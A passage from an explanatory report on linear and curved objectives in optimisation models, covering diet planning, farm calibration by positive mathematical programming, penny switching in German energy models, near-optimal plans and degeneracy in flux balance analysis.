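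In the third row, someone has recorded potatoes as containing no water. Potatoes are about 80% water, so this error multiplies their calculated fullness by five. The caps limit the damage to three extra portions of potatoes. As in the two-project budget, the diminishing returns are too weak to protect against so large an error. Even the fifteenth portion of potatoes appears to add 120 units, three times as much as the first portion of bran.

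The error would do less harm if fullness grew with the logarithm of the amount eaten, because the portions would then be proportional to the coefficients. Potatoes would rise from about 4 portions to about 10, which is still a bad mistake, but some bran and molasses would remain in the diet.

Adding a cap moves the corner where the best diet lies, but the best diet is still at a corner. In the third row, the values of bran and molasses still determine how the last portions are divided between them, and swapping those values would move three portions from one to the other. Dantzig also had to find each cap by reading the menu and looking for the next absurdity, and capping bran did not show him whether molasses needed a cap.

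A curved objective affects every food at once, including foods that nobody has thought to check, but someone has to estimate the curve. The 1979 paper *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* treats preference for a food as a function of how much of it people eat and how often. Researchers can estimate the function's coefficients by psychological measurement or from economic data. Economists who model farms instead calibrate curved costs to what farmers already grow.

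In practice, planners often used constraints. Locks (1980) calculated the cheapest adequate diet from 392 foods sold in supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma. With limits on servings, the diet had 20 foods and cost $15.55 a month. Locks then added further constraints to produce a second diet that was more varied and palatable.

### How recent diet models keep menus acceptable

Many current diet models start from what people already eat and look for the smallest change that meets the nutritional requirements. *Application of acceptability in dietary optimisation models* (Baungaard, Aceves-Martins and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies designed to produce acceptable diets. Of these, 31 minimised the change from a current diet or pattern of spending, and 32 set lower and upper bounds on foods. The width of the bounds varied. Some studies used percentiles of what people eat, while others allowed,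 for example, 80% to 120% of current intake.

The results depend heavily on how a model measures change. *A methodological framework for deriving the German food-based dietary guidelines 2024* (Schäfer, Boeing and colleagues, 2025) compared four penalties for departing from the average German diet. Each penalty was linear or squared, and measured change in grams or relative to current intake. Every model capped each food group at the 95th percentile of observed intake. The table shows the results for one of the three lists of nutrient goals the researchers tried.

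| Penalty | Food groups changed, out of 255 | Of these, removed entirely | Total change, grams a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, relative | 46 | 20 | 2,784 |
| Linear, in grams | 78 | 58 | 464 |
| Squared, relative | 167 | 18 | 3,413 |
| Squared, in grams | 248 | 101 | 673 |

Under a linear penalty, the tenth gram of change adds as much penalty as the first. The model therefore makes large changes to the few foods that supply missing nutrients at the lowest penalty and leaves the rest unchanged. Under a squared penalty, the first gram adds almost nothing and each further gram adds more, so the model makes small changes to many foods. *Exploring Nutrient-Adequate Sustainable Diet Scenarios That Are Plant-Based but Animal-Optimized* (Huppertz, Blom and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a model of 207 Dutch foods.

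Spreading the changes did not reduce their total size. The squared penalty in grams also removed 101 food groups from the diet, mostly ones that people eat less than a gram of per day. Cutting a food from half a gram to nothing adds only 0.25 to that penalty. Baungaard and colleagues suggest that, among linear models, relative penalties produce smaller changes across more foods. Schäfer and colleagues found instead that the relative penalty changed fewer food groups, 46 compared with 78 under the penalty in grams.

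Some of the German results resemble Dantzig's vinegar. When the model had to meet every nutrient goal, the linear penalty in grams led it to supply fluoride with a dry tea ingredient that Germans consume at less than 0.1 grams a day. The linear relative penalty led to large amounts of coffee instead, and total water intake rose from 2.9 litres a day to 5.8. Drinks can supply minerals with almost no calories, so little in the model limited them. After the researchers dropped the goals for nutrients with poor data, including fluoride, and adjusted a few others, water intake fell to 4.6 litres.

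Schäfer and colleagues chose the linear relative penalty for the German guidelines because they wanted a few large changes to common foods. They thought these would be easier to communicate than the small changes to many foods that a curved penalty produces.

Other recent models make different choices. The Norwegian study *Nutritionally adequate, healthy, and climate-friendly diets following the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2023* uses squared relative changes in 53 food groups. The French study *To be climate-friendly, food-based dietary guidelines must include limits on total meat* also squares the changes but first divides each by the food group's standard deviation, so a given change counts for less where intake varies more. *Reducing disease burden through sustainable diets* (2026) combines a linear penalty with caps at the 95th percentile and a separate limit of 80 millilitres of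 fruit juice a day.

All these penalties are based on the assumption that people will accept a diet close to the average one, but few people eat the average diet. Baungaard and colleagues found that only three of the 49 studies assessed the acceptability of their final menus. Those three used measures such as similarity scores and comparisons with dietary trends, which cannot show whether people would eat the food.

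## A two-crop farm and the reading of sensitivity ranges

Many farm models start from what farmers already plant, much as many diet models start from current diets. Economists use farm models to predict how planting will respond to a new price, subsidy or water limit. Linear models often cannot reproduce this year's crops, which makes their predictions for next year hard to trust.

*Positive Mathematical Programming* (Howitt, 1991), a working paper from the University of California, Davis, illustrates the problem with a five-acre farm. Wheat earns more per acre than oats, but farmers grow three acres of wheat and two of oats.

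Lecture slides from UC Davis (2021) give illustrative numbers for the same farm. An acre of wheat yields 69 bushels at $2.98 each and costs $129.62 to grow, for a net return of $76. An acre of oats yields 65.9 bushels at $2.20 each and costs $109.98, for a net return of $35. With w acres of wheat and o acres of oats, the linear model maximises 76w + 35o, subject to w + o being at most 5. The best plan is five acres of wheat, which earns $380. The farmers' actual plan earns $298.

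### Why a linear plan has so few crops

The counting argument that limits the cheapest diet to a few foods also applies to crops. A vertex has at most as many planted crops as binding resource constraints, which are resource limits that hold with equality. Land is the only binding constraint here, so the best plan has one crop unless the two crops tie. If water were also scarce, a vertex could have two crops.

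Agricultural economists call this problem overspecialisation. It is common in models of whole regions, where farmers grow many crops but the modeller can justify only a few constraints. According to Howitt, land, soil type, sometimes water, and some contracts and quotas are real limits, but labour and machinery usually are not. A farmer short of labour can pay overtime, which raises costs but does not stop planting. Even a 1978 national model with a quadratic objective and 103 producing regions tended towards one commodity per region, as its builders noted.

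### What the sensitivity figures mean

Linear programming software usually reports how sensitive the plan is to the numbers in the model. The report includes each resource's shadow price, which is how much the best value would rise with one more unit of that resource. On this farm, an extra acre would go to wheat, so the shadow price of land is $76. Under the linear model, the farmer should rent another acre if the rent is less than $76.

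The reduced cost of a crop that is not in the plan is how much its return must rise before it can enter. *Analyzing Solutions*, a chapter of a LINDO software manual, calculates it by valuing the resources the crop uses at their shadow prices, then subtracting the crop's profit. An acre of oats uses land worth $76 and earns $35, so its reduced cost is $41.

The allowable range of a weight is the interval over which it can move, with all other weights fixed, without changing the best plan. The range is $35 or more for wheat and $76 or less for oats. Wheat can therefore lose up to $41 an acre without changing the best plan. At exactly $41 the crops tie, and beyond that all five acres switch to oats.

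A range that looks wide as a percentage of net return can be much narrower as a percentage of price. A 20% fall in the wheat price is enough to cut wheat's net return by $41 an acre, or 54%. The net return is the difference between two larger numbers, revenue and cost, so a modest percentage error in either becomes a large percentage error in the weight.

The range also doesn't show how much the best plan earns. If wheat earns $40 less per acre, planting only wheat is still best, but the farm's income falls from $380 to $180. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe a $100,000 investment that would earn $40,000 if bond yields rose by half a percent and lose $60,000 if they fell by half a percent.

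### When several returns change together

Suppose the wheat price turns out 12% lower than expected and the oat price 12% higher. Wheat now earns $51.33 an acre and oats earn $52.40. Both returns are well inside their allowable ranges, but the best plan switches to oats. Each range is correct only if the other crop's return stays the same.

A textbook chapter, *Duality Theory and Sensitivity Analysis*, gives the 100% rule for testing simultaneous changes. The rule adds up each weight's change as a share of the largest change allowed in that direction. If the total is 100% or less, the original plan is still optimal. Here wheat's fall of $24.67 is 60.2% of its allowance and oats' rise of $17.40 is 42.4%. The total is 102.6%, so the rule does not guarantee that wheat remains best.

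The rule works because the optimality region is convex. Suppose wheat's return falls by a share a of its allowance and oats' return rises by a share b. The new weights are then

(1 − a − b) × (76, 35) + a × (35, 35) + b × (76, 76)

If a + b is at most 1, this is a weighted average of three weight vectors. Planting only wheat is optimal for each of them, although it ties with oats for the last two. Because a plan's value is linear in the weights, planting only wheat is also optimal for the average.

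The best plan can stay the same even when the total is above 100%. A 20% fall in the wheat price alone would reduce wheat's return to $34.88, just below that of oats. But if the oat price also falls by 20%, oats earn only $6 an acre, and wheat remains best. The textbook has a similar example in which two weights both fall from 3 to 2. Their shares are 133% and 33%, but the optimal plan stays the same because the direction of the weights hasn't changed.

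*The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* instead gives a single percentage within which all the chosen weights can vary independently without changing the plan. For the two net returns it is 37%, because a 37% fall in wheat's return and a 37% rise in oats' return make them equal. For the two crop prices it is only 11.7%. A planner therefore has to decide which numbers are uncertain, and whether they are likely to move together, before any of these percentages is useful.

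### Working backwards from what farmers plant

The allowable ranges don't explain why farmers grow two acres of oats. They could be making a mistake that costs them $82, or 22% of what they could earn. Howitt instead assumes that they are maximising expected net income and that the recorded figures leave something out. Extra acres of wheat may be on less suitable soil, for example, or strain the farm's machinery and management. Each additional acre of wheat would then cost more than the one before.

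Positive mathematical programming is a method for inferring this missing curvature from the farmers' own choices. It is called "positive" because it aims to describe what farmers do, whereas a normative model recommends what they should do. Howitt also published the method as a journal article, *Positive Mathematical Programming* (Howitt, 1995), which had 432 citations on the EconPapers index by July 2025.

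For the five-acre farm, the calculation has three steps.

1. Cap each crop very slightly above its observed acreage and solve the linear problem. Wheat reaches its cap of just over three acres, and oats fill the remaining land. If the cap on wheat rose by an acre, wheat would replace an acre of oats, so the cap's shadow price (its multiplier) is 76 − 35 = $41. The small margin above the observed acreage matters because, without it, all three limits would bind at once and the shadow prices would not be unique.
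2. Replace wheat's constant cost with a marginal cost of α + γw, which starts at α and rises by γ with each acre. The average cost of w acres is then α + γw/2. At three acres, the average must equal the recorded $129.62. The marginal cost must be $41 higher, so that the farmer gains nothing by replacing a little oats with wheat. The difference between marginal and average cost is γw/2, so γ = 2 × 41 / 3 = 27.33 and α = 129.62 − 41 = 88.62.
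3. Remove the caps and solve the problem with the new cost of wheat.

The objective is now 117w − 13.67w² + 35o. The marginal net return of wheat, 117 − 27.33w, equals the $35 from oats at three acres. The model therefore gives three acres of wheat and two of oats without caps, and the plan earns $298, as the farm records imply.

Oats keep their constant cost in this version. They are the less profitable crop, so their cap does not bind and its shadow price of zero gives no information about a curve. An extra acre of land would now go to oats, so the shadow price of land is $35 instead of $76. If a neighbour offered an acre for $50 in rent, the farmer should accept under the linear model and refuse under the curved one.

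### How the models respond to a lower wheat return

Economists could also reproduce the observed crops by keeping both the linear objective and the caps. The table shows wheat acreage under each model as wheat's net return falls.

| Fall in wheat's net return per acre | Linear | Linear, capped at 3 and 2 acres | Curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| $20 | 5 | 3 | 2.27 |
| $40 | 5 | 3 | 1.54 |
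| $42 | 0 | 3 | 1.46 |
| $80 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Under the curved model, a fall of $41 moves 1.5 acres from wheat to oats, with each dollar moving the same acreage, but under the linear model, increasing the fall from $40 to $42 switches the whole farm from wheat to oats.

The capped model matches this year's crops, but its planting plan does not respond to the wheat return until wheat loses money. Three acres then lie idle because oats cannot expand beyond two acres. Howitt objects to tight caps because they restrict what the model can predict after a change in policy, even though they may describe the base year well.

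If the curved model is true, a farmer who follows the linear one and plants only wheat earns about $243 instead of $298, a loss of 18%. The linear model forecasts $380 for that plan. By the fifth acre, the marginal cost of wheat has risen to $225, more than the $206 an acre brings in. The loss is exactly half the slope times the square of the two acres moved, or 13.67 × 4 = $54.67. As in the two-project budget, a linear model leads to a worse choice when the true best choice is a mixture.

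### What one year of planting cannot show

Howitt chose the curve to make the model match the observed acreage, so the match is no evidence that the slope is right. Heckelei and Wolff (2003), in *Estimation of constrained optimisation models for agricultural supply analysis*, point out that the observed plan gives only one condition for each crop. With N crops, a general quadratic cost function has N + N(N + 1)/2 unknown parameters, so a two-crop model has five unknowns and only two conditions.

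In the wheat example, the observed plan fixes the marginal cost at the third acre at $170.62, but not how marginal cost changes up to that acre. The next table compares three straight lines through this point. The middle one is Howitt's, which also keeps the average cost at its recorded value.

| Marginal cost of wheat starts at | Slope | Acres of wheat lost if its return falls by $41 | Loss from planting only wheat |
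|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 56.87 | 0.72 | $114 |
| $88.62 | 27.33 | 1.5 | $55 |
| $129.62 | 13.67 | 3 | $27 |

All three models give three acres of wheat and two of oats in the base year. But the predicted response to the same fall in wheat's return ranges from less than an acre to the entire wheat crop. The estimated loss from planting only wheat varies just as much, and it is smaller where the predicted response is larger.

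Howitt's rule also predicts that farmers will always give up half their wheat if its return falls by its whole advantage over oats, whatever the farm's soils or machinery, as long as the cost of oats stays constant. Suppose wheat earned only $1 an acre more than oats. The slope would be 0.67, and a fall of $1 would move 1.5 acres. Close to a tie, the inferred curvature is so weak that the response is again very large. Howitt recognised that small shadow prices on the caps can cause implausible responses, and suggested replacing them with an outside limit on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%.

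Heckelei and Wolff also object to how the method values land. In the capped linear problem, the least profitable crop alone determines the shadow price of land. In the final model, the curved costs of the other crops can affect it too. The two values agree in the example above because oats keep a constant cost. If outside evidence puts the supply elasticity of oats at 2 and Howitt's formula is used for a curved oat cost, the final model gives 3.57 acres of wheat and 1.43 of oats. The value of land drops to about $19, although the wheat curve was calculated with land valued at $35. Howitt expected the mismatch in acreage to be slight and proposed an extra calibration step for when it is not.

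### Using more than one observation

Heckelei and Wolff instead skip the capped problem and estimate the cost curve and the shadow prices together. They use the conditions that an optimal plan must satisfy and observations from many farms or years. If returns differ between observations, they can estimate the slope from how acreage varies with returns.

They tested this on artificial data for three crops, where they knew the true parameters, and repeated the test 1,000 times for each sample size. With 20 observations, the estimates were almost correct on average, although individual estimates still varied. The test shows that the method can recover a quadratic curve when the true curve is quadratic, but not that farmers' costs have that form.

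*Positive Mathematical Programming Approaches* (Heckelei, Britz and Zhang, 2012) reviewed how modellers had responded to these criticisms. A single observation doesn't show how supply responds, so most applications by then used outside information, usually elasticities. Few used many observations, probably because the calculations are difficult. One exception used nine years of data from 117 Belgian sugar beet farms. Another estimated 217 regional models for the European Union, covering 23 crop activities. None of the estimation studies tested how statistically certain the parameters were.

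A better way to check a curve is to test how well it predicts planting in a year that the modeller did not use to choose it. Heckelei and colleagues describe a 2010 study that adjusted the curvature of a farm model to improve its forecasts across two periods. The adjusted model then outperformed the standard version of positive mathematical programming on data kept aside for testing.

*Paper on calibration of agricultural economic models* (2012) describes California's Statewide Agricultural Production model, which applies the method to irrigated farming. The UC Davis slides show how the calibration can use outside elasticities. The modellers replace the quadratic cost with an exponential one. Among the exponential curves that reproduce the observed land use, they choose the one that fits the elasticities best by least squares. The modelled response still depends on the quality of those elasticities,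 but it no longer depends on the gap between two crops' average returns.

### What the curve represents

A curve that predicts acreage well may still predict other things badly. Suppose the cost of wheat rises because farmers use more fertiliser on poorer land. Multiplying total acreage by the average amount of fertiliser per acre will then give the wrong figure for how much more fertiliser farmers use when they plant more wheat. Heckelei and colleagues consider this a serious gap, since economists often choose these models to study farming's effects on the environment. They found few attempts to explain what the added costs stand for.

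One possible explanation is risk, since a farmer may grow oats because a bad year for wheat would be ruinous with no other crop. The best plan can then be a mixture even if every acre of wheat costs the same to grow. Planting only wheat would still earn more on average, and the $55 loss would reflect the farmer's dislike of risk, not money missing from the accounts. Subsidised crop insurance could lead such a farmer to plant more wheat, but it would have little effect on a farmer whose remaining land is unsuitable for wheat.

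One year's acreage is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Liu, van Kooten and Duan (2020), in *Calibration of agricultural risk programming models using positive mathematical programming*, compared three ways of separating farmers' attitudes to risk from their costs, using historical crop insurance data from southern Alberta. One assumed a logarithmic utility function, and the other two an exponential one.

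## Germany's energy model and a five per cent change in cost

Planners of future energy systems often use linear models that minimise total cost. In these models, a slight change in the cost of one technology can make another replace it entirely, which energy modellers call penny switching. Farm economists can infer missing costs from what farmers planted last year, but energy planners have no such record because nobody has built the system yet.

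Lopion, Markewitz and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Cost Uncertainties in Energy System Optimization Models*. Their model covers Germany's energy supply, buildings, transport and industry, with about 900 components. It finds the cheapest system for 2050 that emits 80% less carbon dioxide than Germany did in 1990. They ran it once with a constant investment cost per kilowatt for each technology, which makes the model linear, and once with a cost per kilowatt that rises with capacity, which makes it quadratic.

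### Offshore wind at different prices

At an investment cost of €2,530 per kilowatt, the linear model builds 57.1 gigawatts (GW) of offshore wind. If the cost is 5% lower, it builds 75 GW, the most the modellers thought Germany had room for. If the cost is 10% higher, it builds none. In the quadratic version, changing the cost by 10% in either direction changes the capacity by only 3.7 GW.

The linear model is so sensitive because offshore and onshore wind cost nearly the same per unit of electricity. In Germany, an offshore turbine costs about twice as much per kilowatt as an onshore one, but it also produces about twice as much electricity per kilowatt. Open-field and rooftop solar panels are close substitutes too. Field panels are slightly cheaper, so the linear plan for 2050 has no rooftop panels. The quadratic plan has similar amounts of field and rooftop solar, and more onshore wind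 than the linear plan.

Some linear energy models jump less than this. The German model has no geography, so all its offshore wind sites are equally windy. In a model with many regions, wind and sunshine vary from place to place, so the regions switch technologies at different costs and the total changes in smaller steps. In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, Neumann and Brown (2021) used a linear model of Europe with 37 regions. They found that cubic polynomials in five technology costs could predict the optimal capacity of most technologies with an average error below 4%. Such smooth functions would probably fit badly if whole technologies switched at once. The errors were larger for offshore wind and batteries, which some of the plans hardly used.

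### How a range of project costs becomes a rising marginal cost

Lopion and colleagues based their curve on the costs of real projects. Among 80 onshore wind turbines built in Germany between 2010 and 2015, the investment cost ranged from €857 to €1,613 per kilowatt. Apart from a few outliers, the costs were spread almost evenly over the range. Ground conditions, local construction costs and transport explain some of the differences.

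The quadratic model assumes that developers build the cheapest projects first. The cost of the next kilowatt then rises in a straight line, from the bottom of the range when there is no capacity to the top when capacity reaches its upper limit. If C is the average cost, s is half the width of the range and X is the upper limit, then at capacity x:

marginal cost = C − s + 2sx/X

total cost = (C − s)x + sx²/X

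The squared term supplies the curvature. A wider range or a lower limit makes the marginal cost rise faster.

Suppose a country needs 10 GW, and technologies A and B could each supply all of it. A costs €1,000 per kilowatt on average and B costs €1,020. With constant costs, the cheapest plan uses only A. If each technology's costs instead range from €300 below its average to €300 above, the marginal cost starts at €700 for A and €720 for B, and rises by €60 with each gigawatt of that technology. The cheapest plan then uses 5.17 GW of A and 4.83 GW of B, at which point both have a marginal cost of €1,010.

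The table shows how the plan depends on the width of the range. The last column gives the cost of each plan when A and B are at their average costs.

| Cost range around the average | Capacity of A, GW | Capacity that moves if A and B swap costs, GW | Total cost in the model, € million | Total at average costs, € million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| ±€10 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
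| ±€30 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 9,933 | 10,067 |
| ±€100 | 5.50 | 1.00 | 9,595 | 10,090 |
| ±€300 | 5.17 | 0.33 | 8,598 | 10,097 |

Lopion and colleagues warn that their results depend on the assumed cost range. Wider ranges and tighter capacity limits make the shares of competing technologies more even. The quadratic plan is less sensitive to average costs, but it is sensitive to other numbers the modeller must choose. In the example, doubling the upper limits to 20 GW with a range of ±€300 would double the capacity that moves, to 0.67 GW.

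Lopion and colleagues also warn that the quadratic model's total cost is systematically too low if it uses the same average costs as the linear model. A plan that stops short of a technology's upper limit includes only its cheaper projects, so their average cost is below C. They suggest either accepting the lower total as a realistic effect of markets or recalculating it afterwards with the real average costs. In the example with a range of ±€300, the quadratic model's total is 14% below the linear model's, but at average costs the same plan is 1% more expensive than the linear model's plan.

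Offshore wind's own cost curve cannot explain all of the stability in the German results. If a 10% change in cost shifts the whole curve by €253 per kilowatt, a response of only 3.7 GW would require the marginal cost to rise by about €68 per kilowatt with each added gigawatt. Over 75 GW, it would rise by more than €5,100 per kilowatt, and a range that wide centred on €2,530 would start below zero. The rest of the stability probably comes from the rising costs of onshore wind and other competitors in the model.

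The quadratic version of the German model took only about twice as long to solve as the linear one. In single-year tests with other models and settings, the ratio of quadratic to linear solving time ranged from 0.43 to 3.68. A conventional sensitivity analysis would need a separate run for every combination of costs.

### What the switch can cost

Suppose planners assume that offshore wind costs €2,530 per kilowatt, but the true cost is 5% lower. They build 57.1 GW when 75 GW would be best. No other cost is wrong, so by the first-order bound the loss is at most €126.50 per kilowatt times 17.9 GW, or about €2.3 billion of investment.

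If the true cost is 10% higher, the best plan has no offshore wind. The loss from building 57.1 GW is then at most €253 per kilowatt times 57.1 GW, or about €14.4 billion. Over a 25-year lifetime with 4% interest, that is about €0.9 billion a year. Fixed running costs, which the model sets as a percentage of investment, would add somewhat to these figures.

The actual loss may be much smaller, because it depends on where the tie lies. If the plan switches from 57.1 GW of offshore wind to none in a single step when the cost is 5% higher, the loss at 10% is €7.2 billion. If it switches at 9%, the loss is €1.4 billion. At the tie there is no loss, even though the two plans differ by about €144 billion of investment in offshore wind.

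If costs rise as the quadratic model assumes, failing to react to a 10% change costs even less, about €0.5 billion. The best capacity moves by 3.7 GW, and the gain from each further kilowatt of adjustment falls roughly evenly from €253 to zero over that range, so the loss is about half of €253 per kilowatt times 3.7 GW.

### When the jump is correct

*The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022), a later study with the same German model, uses the cost ranges to avoid penny switching. It acknowledges that the switch "follows the logic of strict cost optimization", but considers the results implausible compared with real markets. However, if every kilowatt of a technology really costs the same, the linear model's abrupt switch is correct, and planners who imposed a cost curve would pay for a mixture that has no cost advantage.

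Cost differences between projects justify a rising marginal cost curve only if developers can tell in advance which projects will be cheap. Lopion and colleagues describe the local factors behind these differences as hard to predict in national planning. If developers cannot predict them either, the next project has the same expected cost however many they have already built, and a linear model with the average cost would be correct. Developers probably know some of these factors in advance, such as water depth, but not others.

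Costs can also fall as an industry gains experience, which bends the total cost curve the other way and favours concentrating on one technology. Such a curve can create several local optima, so the solvers that Lopion and colleagues used cannot handle it directly. The researchers suggest approximating it with straight line segments. They think a model can include both effects, since learning takes decades while projects differ from one another at any one time.

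Lopion and colleagues also argue that the quadratic plan is more realistic because it includes rooftop panels, which Germans do install. This is evidence that the curve describes how people invest, but it is weaker evidence about which system is cheapest, because a household that buys solar panels is not trying to minimise the national cost of energy.

On the other hand, constant costs are hard to defend all the way to the upper limit. In the linear model, the 75th gigawatt of offshore wind costs the same as the first, and the 76th is impossible. Good sites are more likely to run out gradually.

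### Near-optimal plans as an alternative to curvature

Another response to penny switching is to keep the linear model but report more than one plan. Modelling to generate alternatives is a family of methods for finding plans that differ from the cheapest one but cost only slightly more. According to *Funplex* (Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues, 2024), these methods began in water management and spread to energy planning in the past decade.

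Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, used a simple version:

1. Find the lowest possible total cost.
2. Add a constraint that the total cost must be no more than, say, 5% above this minimum.
3. Minimise the capacity of one technology under that constraint, then maximise it.
4. Repeat for the other technologies.

The plans that satisfy the cost constraint form the near-optimal set. This set is convex, so every capacity between a technology's minimum and maximum occurs in some near-optimal plan. But these ranges do not show which combinations of capacities are possible. For example, a plan with very little wind power may need a lot of solar power.

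Searching for near-optimal plans differs from changing the costs and solving the model again. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) points out that each plan found by changing the costs is optimal for its own costs but may not be near-optimal for the original ones. Neumann and Brown recommend using both approaches, because varying the costs deals with uncertain data, while near-optimal plans allow for considerations the model leaves out, such as public opposition to power lines.

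One model covered a fully renewable European electricity system with 100 regions. The cheapest plan cost €246 billion a year and took 55% of its electricity from offshore wind. Even an extra 0.5%, or about €1.2 billion a year, allowed a large range of investments. With an extra 10%, planners could leave out onshore wind, offshore wind or solar power, but not all three. They still needed some wind power, some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines to stay within that 10%.

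Brown and Glaum (2026), in *Energy Systems*, a lecture at TU Berlin, describe the plan a model picks near the minimum as random because total cost changes so little there. But a 10% increase in total cost is still about €25 billion a year. The near-optimal set shows what planners could get for this money, but not whether it is worth spending.

The ranges also depend on the assumed costs, so in their 2021 study Neumann and Brown repeated the search for many combinations of technology costs. Plans with 100 to 1,000 GW of solar power stayed within 8% of the minimum cost in at least 90% of the combinations. Leaving out offshore wind very probably raised the total cost by no more than 4%. The study covered only electricity and used one year of weather data.

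*G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) gives capacity ranges for a European electricity model that also allows gas power. Every capacity in these ranges is possible at no more than 5% above the minimum cost.

| Technology | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Offshore wind, fixed foundations | 49 GW | 159 GW |
| Offshore wind, floating | 0 GW | 78 GW |
| Solar panels, fixed | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
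| Solar panels, sun-tracking | 0 GW | 964 GW |
| Gas turbines | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Batteries | 0 GWh | 2,336 GWh |
| Hydrogen storage | 0 TWh | 164 TWh |

G-ORACLE maps which combinations of the eight capacities are possible, not just the range of each one. Most earlier methods gave no measure of how much of the near-optimal set they had missed. G-ORACLE keeps an inner region, made up of all mixtures of the plans found so far, and an outer region that is certain to contain the whole set. Each round, it finds the point of the outer region farthest from the inner one, then the near-optimal plan closest to that point. The farthest point is always a vertex of the outer region, for much the same reason that a linear objective has an optimal vertex, so the program only has to check vertices.

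In the European model, the gap between the two regions shrank to 4% of each technology's range after 247 rounds. Finding the farthest point never took more than 7 seconds, while the same step took more than 8 hours by round 94 with an earlier method, ORACLE.

### Plans that hold up under several price forecasts

In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) require a plan to be near-optimal under every price forecast they consider. They modelled the heat, steam, cooling and electricity supply of a German industrial site from 2025 to 2045, with seven scenarios for the prices of electricity, gas, hydrogen and carbon dioxide certificates.

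Optimising for one scenario at a time produced plans that relied on either natural gas or hydrogen, whichever was cheaper in that scenario. In its worst scenario, each plan cost between 6.1% and 30.9% more than the best plan for that scenario. The largest loss came from a plan that assumed a certificate price of about €123 a tonne in 2045, in a scenario where the price reached €700. This mistake is costly because the error in the price is so large, unlike a switch between nearly tied options caused by a one-penny change.

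Schricker and colleagues then minimised the largest percentage loss across the seven scenarios. The resulting plan includes connections to both the gas and hydrogen grids and costs at most 2.2% more than the best plan for each scenario. Each scenario's cost is linear, but the largest of several linear functions is convex. The plan that minimises it can therefore be a mixture, even without a quadratic cost.

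Allowing a larger loss gives planners more choice, but with diminishing returns. With a limit of 3.5% in every scenario, the capacity ranges were on average about 60% as wide as with a limit of 10%. Much of the width came from surplus capacity, which is equipment added without replacing anything else and then left largely unused. A high maximum in a near-optimal range may therefore show only that the budget allows for equipment the site does not need.

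## Cell metabolism and plans that tie for best

In the energy models, plans with very different capacities often cost almost the same. In linear models of cell metabolism, very different plans often tie exactly for the best objective value. Biologists use these models to predict which reactions a cell uses, and when plans tie, that prediction can depend on the software.

### Flux balance analysis

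A cell turns nutrients into energy and new cell material through hundreds of chemical reactions. Biologists call the rate of a reaction its flux. Flux balance analysis predicts these rates with a linear program, which workshop slides, UW-Madison's *Alternate Solutions* (2008), write as:

maximise c·v, subject to S·v = 0 and lower limits ≤ v ≤ upper limits

Here v is the list of fluxes, and S lists how much of each substance every reaction makes or uses. The condition S·v = 0 means that the cell uses each internal substance as fast as it makes it. The limits apply to rates such as glucose uptake. The weights in c are usually 1 for growth, which the model represents as a reaction that combines the ingredients of a new cell, and 0 for everything else.

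Suppose a cell can take in at most 10 units of a nutrient per hour. It can turn them into new cell material by route A or route B, and each route can process at most 8 units per hour. If a units go through route A and b units through route B, growth is a + b. This is the two-variable example from the start of the report with weights (1, 1), for which several plans tie for best. The best growth rate is 10, and the cell can reach it with any a from 2 to 8 and b = 10 − a.

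Exact ties would almost never occur if the weights were random, but in flux balance analysis nearly all of them are zero. Any change in the fluxes that satisfies the constraints and leaves growth the same therefore has no effect on the objective, and metabolism allows many such changes. Mahadevan and Schilling (2003), in *The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models*, trace the ties to redundancy in the reaction network, where different routes often have the same net result. Energy models have ties for similar reasons, for example because some technologies cost nothing to use.

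### How ties and surplus constraints mislead sensitivity reports

Linear programmers use "degeneracy" for two different problems. Dual degeneracy is a tie between optimal plans. Primal degeneracy occurs when more constraints meet at a vertex than are needed to fix its position. Either can make a sensitivity report misleading, though such reports are reliable when the optimal plan is unique and its vertex is nondegenerate.

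Suppose a solver returns the plan with 8 units through A and 2 through B. Its report will show that this plan stays best however far A's weight rises, but not if the weight falls at all. If the solver instead returns the plan with 2 units through A and 8 through B, the report will show that this plan stays best as A's weight falls to zero, but not if the weight rises at all. Each report gives the correct range for the returned plan but does not describe the other plan.

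A guide to the modelling software GAMS shows the output of two solvers on the same small shipping problem. For the cost of the route from Seattle to New York, CPLEX gives a range that allows a fall of 0.009 but no rise, while OSL gives one that allows an unlimited rise but no fall. The unlimited rise makes sense if OSL's plan does not use the route. Both ranges stop at the current cost, which is usually a sign of degeneracy.

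Suppose that each unit through route A uses 2 units of oxygen, each unit through B uses 1, and the cell has 18. This adds a surplus constraint, 2a + b ≤ 18, which rules out no further plans but passes through the vertex (8, 2). Three constraints now meet there, although two would fix the point. Suppose also that A yields 1.5 units of growth per unit of nutrient and B yields 1, so that (8, 2) is the only best plan.

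A solver identifies the vertex by a basis, which here amounts to two of the three constraints, and the range it reports for A's weight depends on which two it uses. The nutrient limit and A's own limit give a range of 1 and up, which is correct because the plan is best whenever A's weight is at least 1. The nutrient and oxygen limits give a range of only 1 to 2, which is too narrow.

The shadow price of the nutrient also depends on the basis. Removing one unit of nutrient reduces growth by 1, because B processes less. Adding one unit raises growth by only 0.5, because oxygen is then scarce and the cell has to move a unit from A to B. A single reported price is therefore wrong for one of the two directions.

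The documentation for another solver, MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, includes both kinds of error in one example, in which three plants supply four stores. A table gives the first plant's supply limit a shadow price of 3, which is valid only if the limit falls. The sample output for the same problem gives a price of 1, which is valid only if the limit rises. The table also correctly shows that the cost of shipping from that plant to the first store can rise by 3 before the plan stops being best, while the output allows a rise of only 1. MOSEK warns that this type of analysis takes little computation but can mislead.

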